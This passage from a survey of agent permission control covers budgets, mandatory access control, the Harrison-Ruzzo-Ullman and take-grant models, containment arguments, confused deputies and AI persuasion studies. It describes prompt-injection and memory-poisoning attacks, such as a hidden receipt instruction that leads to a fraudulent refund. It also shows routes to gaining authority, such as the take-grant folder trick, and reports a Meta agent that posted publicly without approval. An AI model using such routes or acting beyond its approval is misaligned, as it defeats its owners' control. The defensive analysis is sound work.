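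The main combination the system forbids is untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing something. When one of these is present, s is 1.5, and when two are present, it is 3. The system refuses to add the third at any price. Each one counts until the session ends, even if the agent has given the permission back, because the agent may remember what it read.

The model receives these costs before choosing what to do. In a worked example, an agent has to repair a public program and has already read comments from strangers. Permission to read the code costs 1.5 units a minute, and permission to both read and write it costs 12. An agent that reads first, requests write access only once it has found the fix, and then returns both permissions spends 93 units and can write for six minutes. An agent that borrows both permissions at the start for twenty minutes spends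 240.

A separate program, the issuer, enforces the ceiling and the budget whatever the model does. If e is the total weight of the borrowed permissions at any moment, then over a period of length T

∫ e dt ≤ b + rT + Δ

where b is the budget at the start, r is the rate at which it refills, and Δ is any extra that the owner approves. In the example, the budget is at most 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. Without extra approval, an agent can therefore hold no more than 900 unit-minutes in an hour, which would be fifteen read permissions for the full hour if s and h stayed at 1.

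This guarantee holds only if every action the agent can take goes through the issuer, which is hard to ensure because tools often hold their own credentials. The guarantee also limits only how long an agent holds permissions, and the agent can still do harm in that time, since a secret can leak in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want irreversible actions either to require approval each time or to fall under the ceiling.

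Parkinson and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated attack, in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, but the ceiling prevents it from publishing the code. They chose the simulation's parameters to show how the method works, and haven't tested whether real models would respond to the costs. They acknowledge that a model might ignore the costs or save budget by doing the task badly.

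The office agent would exceed this limit immediately, because it reads invitations from outsiders, which are untrusted input, has access to the manager's calendar, which is sensitive, and can send data out by email. The manager would have to approve each message as an exception, or the company would have to redesign the agent.

### A mandatory access control framework

Under mandatory access control, central rules determine who can do what, and the programs subject to those rules can't change them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework of this kind for agents. The paper defines privilege escalation more broadly than usual, as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request.

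SEAgent works in three steps:

1. Someone labels each tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy.
2. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its policies, which can allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

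One policy blocks any call that would write or execute something of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered outside information led to the call. Another stops the agent from sending an email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two sets of prompt injection attacks, and none succeeded. The attacks in one set, AgentDojo, succeeded 39 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8 percent of the time against an earlier defence, IsolateGPT. In a test with ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5 percent of those that needed more than two tools and none of those that needed one or two.

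SEAgent had a mixed effect on the quality of work. It made more correct tool calls than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool or at least three, but fewer on tasks with two (71 against 79 percent). In a separate test with its memory component switched on, SEAgent scored 50 percent against 74 on two-tool tasks, and the average time for a one-tool task rose from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds.

SEAgent's perfect score against attacks depends on accurate labels, which a language model assigned and people corrected, and on policies written for the kinds of attack in the test. Labels also determine which legitimate tasks it blocks. The two it wrongly blocked had both used Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered", before recording health data or booking an appointment. If the company gave the office agent's calendar the same label because outsiders can send invitations, SEAgent might stop the agent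 from telling the team about the meeting.

If no policy matches a call, SEAgent allows it, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. As a result, SEAgent wrongly blocks fewer tasks, but it also lets through dangerous patterns that nobody has foreseen.

Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate privileges only when hostile outside input prompts them to. Most of their policies therefore apply only when there is an untrusted source somewhere along the path. If an agent misused a tool on its own initiative, with no such source on the path, SEAgent would allow the call. The email policy is an exception because it checks for sensitive data instead. Noyan's system and elastic least privilege, by contrast, treat the agent itself as a possible adversary.

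### What narrow permissions cost

Davidovich and colleagues measured how strict limits affected twelve coding agents on 89 programming tasks. Under the strictest policy, which combined the network, file and administrator restrictions described above, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16 to 167 percent. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest increase in cost.

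The policy made seven of the tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent. When the agents failed, they mostly ran out of time or produced wrong solutions, and they rarely gave up early. In a closer study of two tasks, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as assembling a blocked tool from its source code.

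Most of the loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy. Success on these tasks fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent, but it hardly changed on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. An owner may therefore be able to predict the loss by checking whether the usual way of doing a job still works under the restrictions. The agents didn't know about the limits in advance, which may have made the loss larger than necessary. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions lowered success, not how well they protect.

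In Noyan's results, stricter settings granted fewer unnecessary permissions but withheld necessary ones more often. The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of tasks at the recommended setting, 27 percent at the strictest and 16 percent at the loosest. Weighted by risk, the loosest setting granted more than twice as much unnecessary permission as the strictest. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that at least nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No setting met both conditions.

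A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld necessary permissions less often but granted unnecessary ones more often. Noyan thinks a better model would not help much, because the permissions are too coarse. "Read the database", for example, covers both harmless and sensitive records. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites another study in which leading models both left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't need. If the same model makes both mistakes, telling it to be more cautious or more generous won't fix both.

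The timing of a check also affects how many legitimate tasks it blocks. Noyan switched off the small model and applied the combination rules to every permission a department could hold. The rules then blocked 31 percent of the data analysts' legitimate tasks because the analysts' permissions included both halves of a forbidden pair, though none of the blocked tasks used both. Checking for the pair when the agent tries to use it would avoid nearly all of these failures, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

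Even with perfect information, there may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. About 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft's service and 3 percent on Google's had more than one minimal set, with each set authorising different operations. Someone has to choose between them, and Microsoft's risk scale may not help, since it puts a grant that covers 355 operations on the same level as one that covers 11.

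The smallest set of permissions an agent needs also depends on how it does the task. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan to analyse approved records locally with a plan to send a larger collection to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task needs far less. They suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan that its current permissions allow, and ask for more only if it finds none.

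But an agent often can't compare plans until it has looked at the material. Zhou and Zhang propose authorising limited exploration first and treating any wider access as a separate request. The office agent could read the calendar, discover that the only free hour clashes with a client meeting, and ask for permission to move it. The manager would then have to decide whether moving one meeting requires access to the whole calendar.

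## Can anyone prove in advance that a system will gain no new permissions?

The controls described so far check an agent's requests as they arrive. An owner might want the stronger assurance of a proof, before the agent starts, that no sequence of allowed steps will ever give it a permission it now lacks. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can settle this question for every system. Some designs, however, can be checked quickly.

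### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues represent a system's permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, which is a program or user that can act. Each column stands for an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights to the object. For the office agent, part of the table might look like this:

| | Calendar | Inbox |
|---|---|---|
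| Manager | own, read, write | own, read, write |
| Secretary | read, write | |
| Agent | read | |

Subjects also count as objects, because one program can have rights over another. The full table therefore has three more columns, which are empty here.

The table changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed list of operations. The six kinds of operation are entering a right in a cell, deleting a right from a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. A typical command lets the owner of a file share it with someone else. It tests whether the first person owns the file and, if so, enters "read" in the second person's cell for that file. The manager could use this command to let the agent read the inbox.

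A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that lacked it. A system is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands, starting from the current table, leaks that right. Otherwise it is safe.

By this definition the office system is unsafe for "read", because the manager can share the inbox. Harrison and colleagues point out that leaks aren't necessarily bad, since any interesting system lets people share things. They suggest deleting the trusted subjects from the table before asking whether the system is safe. With the manager's row gone, the question is whether the agent and the secretary could open the inbox by themselves. An answer of "safe" then holds only if the manager doesn't open it for them.

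### Why no algorithm works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved in 1976 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every set of commands, starting table and right, whether the right can leak.

Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A rule for each combination of state and symbol fixes which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will eventually halt.

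An access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

- Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a square becomes a right that the subject has to itself.
- The machine's state becomes another right, which only the subject at the head's position has to itself.
- Each of the machine's rules becomes a command (or two, if the head moves right).

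Suppose the machine has the rule "in state *q*, reading X, write Y, move left and go to state *p*". The matching command runs if a subject has the rights *q* and X to itself and a neighbour owns that subject. The command deletes *q* and X, enters Y in their place, and gives the neighbour the right *p* to itself. The table now represents the tape after the move. If the head moves onto a square it has never visited, a command creates a new subject.

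At most one command can apply at any moment, so the table goes through the same steps as the machine. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state and halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right leaks could therefore determine whether any machine halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

Harrison and colleagues also proved a stronger result, that there is a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table. They designed the commands to imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program.

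Real computers have finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle try every arrangement of the table, but the number of arrangements makes this impractical. Even the small office table has 45 places where a right could be present or absent, giving about 35 trillion arrangements. Harrison and colleagues showed that without commands that create things, the problem is "complete in polynomial space", which puts it in a class of problems for which every known method can take exponentially long.

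They wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, who just have to work on restricted or individual cases. Similarly, they noted, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary programming-language grammar is ambiguous, but designers can still prove that a particular grammar isn't. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the theorem as saying that the question is never decidable. They think it shows that designing an undecidable set of rules is "depressingly easy", and they cite three protection systems for which researchers have proved that the question is decidable.

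### One operation at a time

Harrison and colleagues found one class of systems for which an algorithm exists, those in which every command performs a single operation. Such a command can't create a subject and give it rights in the same step. New subjects therefore all start out blank, and one of them is as useful as many. Deleting rights doesn't help to cause a leak either, because commands test only for rights that are present. From this they concluded that the shortest route to a leak has at most

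g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands before the leak itself, where g is the number of different rights, |S| the number of subjects and |O| the number of objects, subjects included. For the office table this comes to 3 × 4 × 6 + 1 = 73. An algorithm can search every route up to that length and then stop.

The restriction is too severe for real use. Creating a file normally also makes its creator the owner, which takes two operations. Harrison and colleagues said that the result should not be "a cause for celebration", since it would be useful only if someone could extend it to more realistic systems.

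They also noticed that it may be easier to prove a system unsafe than to prove it safe. Listing the commands that lead to a leak is enough to prove that one of these systems is unsafe. They thought that probably no method of proof could guarantee a short proof of safety for every safe system, even in this restricted class.

Almost three decades later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper. One is in the argument about single operations, which several textbooks had reproduced. If a program loses a right and then gets it back, the paper's definition counts this as a leak, because the cell lacked the right just before. This leak requires a deletion, so the proof can't ignore deletions. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, which now uses somewhat longer routes, and the question remains decidable in the single-operation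 case.

The other error concerns whether a permission can leak to one particular object, such as the inbox. Harrison and colleagues thought they could translate this question into their general one, but the translation fails in several cases, for example when a program destroys the object and creates it again. Tripunitara and Li proved by a different route that the question about a particular object is also undecidable in general.

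The main theorem still holds, apart from a trivial gap for machines that start in their final state. Tripunitara and Li also recommend a better definition, under which a system is unsafe only if a right can appear where it was absent at the start. This definition is closer to what an agent's owner wants to know, and it makes the original argument about single operations correct. But the owner's most specific question, whether a particular agent can ever get a particular right to a particular file, is still undecidable for systems in general.

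### The take-grant model

Other researchers responded to the 1976 theorem by looking for a fixed set of rules that is useful and also easy to analyse. In the take-grant model, which Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, developed further, a diagram of arrows replaces the table. An arrow from one item to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. A subject can change the diagram in four ways:

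- **Take:** if it has the "take" right over something, it can copy any right that thing has.
- **Grant:** if it has the "grant" right over something, it can give that thing any right it has itself.
- **Create:** it can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** it can give up rights it has.

Suppose a programming agent has the take right over a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs. The build server may read a password store:

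agent —take→ build server —read→ password store

The agent has no right to read the passwords. But it can apply the take rule once to copy the build server's right, without the server doing anything, and then read them.

Snyder calls it theft when a subject gains a right that nobody who had it at the start grants to anyone. He proved that a subject can steal a right exactly when it doesn't already have the right and could obtain the take right over something that has it.

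Now suppose the company notices the problem and replaces the agent's take right with a grant right. The agent can give the server access to source files but can't copy the server's rights. Theft is impossible, because nobody has the take right over the server and no rule can produce it. The agent can still get the passwords if the server cooperates:

1. The agent creates a folder, over which it has both take and grant rights.
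2. It grants the server the grant right over the folder.
3. The server grants the folder the right to read the password store.
4. The agent takes that right from the folder.

A build server wouldn't normally carry out step 3, but a bug or hostile code in a source file might cause it to. Snyder also worked out how to find the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to move, which is one in the theft and two here.

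To rule out both routes, the company could let the agent write source files to a folder that the server can only read, and remove all take and grant rights between them. No chain of take and grant arrows then connects the agent to anything that may read the passwords. According to Snyder's conditions, no sequence of steps can give the agent that right, even if it creates a thousand helpers and the server cooperates fully. (The server could still copy a password into a file that the agent reads, which would give the agent authority without permission.)

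An algorithm can check this by following the arrows, without trying every sequence of steps, in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Anything a subject creates starts out connected only to its creator, so creating things never joins two groups that were separate. Snyder's conditions also cover chains that include passive objects, where the directions of the arrows matter more because an object can't take part in a trick like the one with the folder.

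The model is simpler than any real operating system. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a Purdue doctoral thesis, concluded that with some extensions the model can help find security flaws in existing systems. In *An Abstract Take/Grant Security Model*, the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel formalised some concepts behind the kernel's protection mechanisms. They used Isabelle, software for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

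### "Only connectivity begets connectivity"

Object-capability systems follow an even simpler rule. A program may use something only if it has a reference to it. The program can't make up a reference, so it must have one from the start, get one by creating something, or receive one in a message.

Suppose program A sends program B a reference to program C. B is now connected to C, but A must already have had references to both, so all three already belonged to one connected group. When a program creates another, the new program starts with only the references its creator supplies. Neither step can join two previously unconnected groups, so no number of such steps can. Miller and Shapiro summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

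This argument is the strongest formal version of the claim that a bounded system stays bounded. It does not depend on what the programs do or how well they do it, so even a program far more intelligent than its designers could not obtain a reference that nothing in its group has.

The rule also lets a customer use software from a supplier she doesn't trust. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Max sells Cassie a calculator program. If Max sends only code and Cassie starts the program herself, it has only the connections she gives it, so she can enter her financial data without the program passing it to Max. If Max offers a calculator already running on his own machines, Cassie can't tell what else it is connected to. A company can get the same assurance as Cassie by running a downloaded AI model in its own sandbox, but not by sending its data to a model on the supplier's machines.

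The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the underlying software enforces the rules correctly. Some programming languages, such as C++, let a program turn an ordinary number into a reference, which breaks the rules. A bug in the operating system could also break them. The proof can't establish how often enforcement fails in practice.

Another assumption is that there are no hidden channels. Miller and Shapiro consider only communication by the system's official means, but two programs that share a processor might also communicate if one keeps the processor busy at certain moments and the other measures the delay. These delays can carry information but not a reference, so the rule still holds within the system.

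But an agent often needs only information, since a password or token is just a string of characters. Miller and Shapiro note that only knowledge limits access to data, so a program that can work out someone's private key has the key. The rule therefore doesn't protect an account on an outside service if the agent can reach the service and learn the password.

The remaining assumption is that nobody outside the model grants access. Every useful system has devices, such as keyboards and network connections, that link it to a world the model doesn't describe. If the office agent emails an administrator and the administrator connects it to the payroll system, two separate groups become one. An analyst could include the administrator in the diagram, but then the agent and the payroll system would be connected from the start, and the rule would not guarantee that they stay apart.

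### Is containing a superintelligence uncomputable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses Turing's result to argue that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. The paper defines an AI as containable if some control strategy stops the AI whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that can tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will do harm.

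No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will do harm. For any Turing machine, one can write a program that first simulates the machine and then carries out some harmful operation. The simulation itself is harmless, so the program does harm exactly if the machine halts. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do.

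The proof is correct, but it rules out only a method that works for every program. It doesn't show that a particular AI system can't be verified, especially one designed to be easy to verify. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk makes this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), giving the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behavior is easy to predict. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

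Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input, because an AI restricted enough for today's methods to verify couldn't help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. CSER replies that designers could build a useful AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. This reply is less convincing for agents that write and run new code as part of their normal work.

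However, an owner can limit an agent that runs arbitrary code without predicting what the code will do. The proof assumes that the program has a harmful operation available. If a sandbox provides no way to send email, no program inside it can send email, whether or not the program ever halts. The owner has to verify only the sandbox, which can be simple, whatever code runs inside it. This works for permissions, which an owner can list, but not for harm in general, because sending a misleading email uses the same operation as sending a helpful one.

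The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the strategy must allow everything that is harmless. Ordinary security controls don't try to do this. A company can block all network traffic from a sandbox, including plenty that is harmless, without working out which is which. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's co-authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that an owner wouldn't know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had finished. The algorithm would be unusable if the owner had to wait for an answer, but the owner can set a time limit and block any action that hasn't been cleared by then. This would block some harmless actions, so it isn't the perfect filter that the theorem rules out, one that keeps every benefit of an arbitrary AI and removes every risk.

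*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) argues similarly that because today's agents, with memory and tools, can carry out any computation, predicting whether one will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, and nobody can quantify the risk in advance. The conclusion doesn't follow. An owner may be unable to predict which permitted actions an agent will take, but can still prove that certain actions are not permitted. Estimating a risk also doesn't require an algorithm that is right about every possible agent.

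Many particular cases of a problem can be solved even when no algorithm solves every case, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples shows. They discuss the "busy beaver" problem, which in one version asks for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can take before it halts. No algorithm can answer this for every number of states. When they wrote, about forty machines with five states were still unsettled. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and proved with the proof-checking software Coq that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps.

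This was the first new busy beaver value in over forty years, even though the machines have only five states. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that the difficulty grows without limit as machines get larger, so the example gives little hope of proving how a large AI model will behave by inspecting it after it is built.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics to propose a way of building aligned systems. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but designers could build a system entirely from operations they have already proved to be aligned, and require every run to end after finitely many steps. Alignment would then come from the architecture instead of being imposed on a finished model. For a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, nobody knows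 what those operations would be. The software that enforces permissions is a more realistic target for proof, since, as CSER points out, researchers have already verified that an operating system was correctly implemented.

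## Can a system do more without gaining any new permission?

An agent can cause more to happen while its permissions stay the same. Proofs like Snyder's don't rule this out, because they concern who can obtain the right to do something directly. An agent's effects also depend on how it combines its permissions and how other programs and people respond. Suppose the office agent's permissions never change. It can read the manager's calendar, send email and run code in a sandbox.

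### Permitted steps with an unintended result

Calendar software usually has a setting for sharing a calendar, and the office agent has no permission to use it. But the agent can read the manager's calendar, run code that turns next week's entries into a table, and email the table to the team. If it does this every Monday, the team can in effect see the calendar, which may please the manager even though nobody decided to share it.

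Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the general pattern "semantic privilege escalation". An agent makes a series of tool calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, each of which is authorised on its own, but

effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ)

goes beyond what someone intended to authorise. (The symbol ∘ means that the calls happen one after another.) The agent exploits no flaw in any software, and every check on a single call gives the correct answer.

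This definition compares an effect with an intention, not with a rule. If authority means everything that an agent's permissions could bring about, the office agent's authority hasn't grown, because the Monday table was possible from the first day. The agent has used a combination of permissions that the manager didn't foresee.

A check that looks only at individual calls can't catch this. Suppose the agent emails a colleague the words "Mill Street Clinic, Tuesday at ten". The message is harmless if the words come from an invitation to the whole team for flu vaccinations, but it breaches privacy if they come from the manager's own medical appointment. The tool, the recipient and the text are identical in both cases, so the check must either block both messages or allow both.

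*AGATE* (2026) describes attacks that spread a harmful effect over several legitimate operations, such as reading a file and forwarding a message. Whether the combination crosses a boundary depends on the order of the operations, their details and who authorised them. A check on the whole sequence therefore needs a record of what the agent has already done.

It also has to determine which of the things the agent read affected the message. When an ordinary program copies a file, the text stays the same, so software can search for it. But a language model might rephrase "cardiology, 10:00" as "he has a health matter in the morning". *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a counterfactual test that separates the influence of protected data from the ordinary variation in a model's output.

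The check also needs an accurate account of what each tool does. *AGATE* points out that software that monitors an agent's tool calls may detect a proposed call but miss effects that remote services cause afterwards. For example, the office agent might email one colleague whose mailbox automatically forwards everything to twenty others.

Even with all this information, a check can enforce only what someone has written down. *Agenra* (2026) presents a system that uses earlier calls to decide on the next one, and its core comes with computer-checked proofs. But the application's developers still have to describe the tools' effects correctly and say which sources to trust. If their policy leaves out a requirement, such as a ban on copying the calendar every week, the system can't enforce it, even with the proofs.

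Some rules are general enough to write in advance. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes one called authority non-escalation. Under this rule, material that an agent reads during a task may supply facts the task needs, but can't by itself add operations, recipients or effects that the user didn't authorise. The office agent could take a team member's address from an invitation, but it couldn't add a recipient just because an invitation contained an instruction to do so. The rule would stop many attacks by outsiders. It wouldn't stop the Monday table if the manager had asked the agent to "keep the team informed about my week", since the manager would have authorised both the emails and the recipients.

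A sequence can also run longer than a check keeps its records. In an invented case from Chu's survey, a customer sends a help-desk agent a receipt with an instruction in microscopic text to remember to approve this customer's refunds above $500 without verification. The agent stores the instruction in its long-term memory. Six weeks later, in a new session, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs show a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second. A check that starts afresh with each session would miss the connection unless it also treated the agent's memory as untrusted.

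### The confused deputy

The office agent can do even more by using other programs. Suppose the company has a program that books meeting rooms for any manager who emails a request. The agent has no access to the room system, but it can send "Room 4, Tuesday at ten" from the manager's address, and the program will book the room.

This is harmless, but the same arrangement once caused a company to lose its billing records. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells this "nearly true story", set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers. The firm provided a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A user could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there.

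The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the output file for the debugging information. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them separate. It should have used its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging information. It was a deputy because it acted for the user, and a confused one because it used its own permission to do so.

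The obvious fixes don't work well. Barring the compiler from writing to other directories would block users who had good reasons to send output there. Barring it from the system directory might block users with legitimate access. Protecting only the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever someone added one. Tymshare let programs choose between their two sources of authority, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

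Hardy's own solution is the object-capability approach, in which the user hands over a reference to a file instead of its name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no such reference to give. `cat` has this same advantage over `cp`.

AI agents are deputies of the same kind. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes an agent as using privileges on the user's behalf, so a small change in its instructions can make it send a payment or run code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) considers an agent inside an application that holds, for example, a payment key. An attacker uses prompt injection to try to make the application send a refund to the wrong account. The paper assumes that the injection will sometimes mislead the model, and examines whether the surrounding software then carries out the request.

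Hardy's solution is harder to apply to agents because people instruct them in ordinary language, which identifies things by name or description. "Refund the Hendersons' last order" describes an order but doesn't include a reference to it. The agent has to use its own access to find the order, just as the compiler used its own access to open files.

Delegation adds more deputies that can be misled. In Chu's example, the help-desk agent also passes cases to a billing agent, along with a summary drawn from its corrupted memory. The billing agent can confirm that the summary came from the help-desk agent, but not that the customer deserves a refund. Chu notes that agents at the bottom of a hierarchy typically carry out instructions from above without checking them, and that a compromised agent can also pass instructions upwards or sideways. Cryptographic signatures aren't enough to prevent this,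 because the compromised agent sends its messages through its normal channel.

A safer billing agent would check what the customer is entitled to instead of relying on the help-desk agent's standing. To do this, it would need the original request and reliable evidence about the order, and a summary can leave out both.

### Advice that people follow

An agent can also affect what people do with their own permissions, without trying to persuade them of anything. The office agent can't spend money, but if it tells the team that the only free hour is at lunchtime, a colleague may order sandwiches on the company's account.

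In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a security incident by giving incorrect advice. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. Only that engineer was supposed to see the reply, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, but the agent posted it publicly without approval. Another employee followed the advice, and as a result, Futurism reports, engineers had access for almost two hours to company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

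In *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann blamed the agent for acting without approval. Meta's spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the engineer should have known better or made other checks. Both descriptions are fair, because nobody had approved the post, although the agent's software evidently allowed it, and a person then exposed the data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* notes that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

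None of these reports suggests that the agent was trying to expose the data, and it apparently gained nothing from the exposure, so the incident does little to show that agents seek wider access. It is good evidence, though, that an agent's effects can go far beyond its own permissions when someone with more access trusts what it writes. Meta's spokesperson added that the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot and that a footer labeled it as one, but the label didn't prevent the mistake.

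### Can AI systems out-persuade people?

An agent that wanted something from people might have to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems do this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand and win bonuses of £1,000.

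In the first two experiments, a conversation with an AI system moved people's attitudes about 14 percentage points further than a control conversation did. The debaters moved attitudes 6 points less than the AI systems did. After coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they were still about 4 points behind. In the third experiment, the AI systems beat 19 canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

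The advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Claims seemed to persuade people whether true or not, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

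In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI system or a canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, while those who talked with a canvasser gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, covers only getting people *to act against their own self-interest*. Changing an opinion in a survey requires no such sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had also already discussed an experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore show that AI systems can beat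 experts at persuasion, but not that they can persuade people to act against their self-interest.

However, an agent that works through other people rarely needs them to harm themselves. A secretary who moves a meeting loses nothing, and the engineer at Meta presumably thought the advice would solve a problem. When someone misuses an employer's access, most of the harm falls on the employer or its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be correct and still provide little protection against this kind of harm.

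There is better evidence that persuasion has limited effects outside such experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

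Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds no evidence that AI is strongly persuading people in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. The effects also fade over time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' effect on participants' attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

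This is reassuring about elections but less so about offices. An agent that wants a meeting moved needs one person to agree only once, so it doesn't matter if that person later changes their mind. The agent can also raise the subject itself, because colleagues expect emails that ask them to do things. However, a short email gives an AI system little chance to use its advantage in volume, and none of these experiments tested requests between colleagues.

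Warnings may help protect people against AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 participants. Some participants learned before the conversation that people can instruct AI models to persuade and to give one-sided information, and this offered some protection. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. It may therefore be more useful to warn people about a message's purpose than to tell them that an AI wrote it.

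### What other programs and people can and will do

An agent that works through others can't get them to do anything they lack the power to do. The office agent can get a room only because the booking program has the right to reserve one, and a colleague without access to the payroll can't change anyone's salary, however persuasive the agent's email is. An owner can therefore limit an agent by limiting the programs and people it can reach. If opening restricted data at Meta had required two engineers to agree, both would have had to accept the bad advice.

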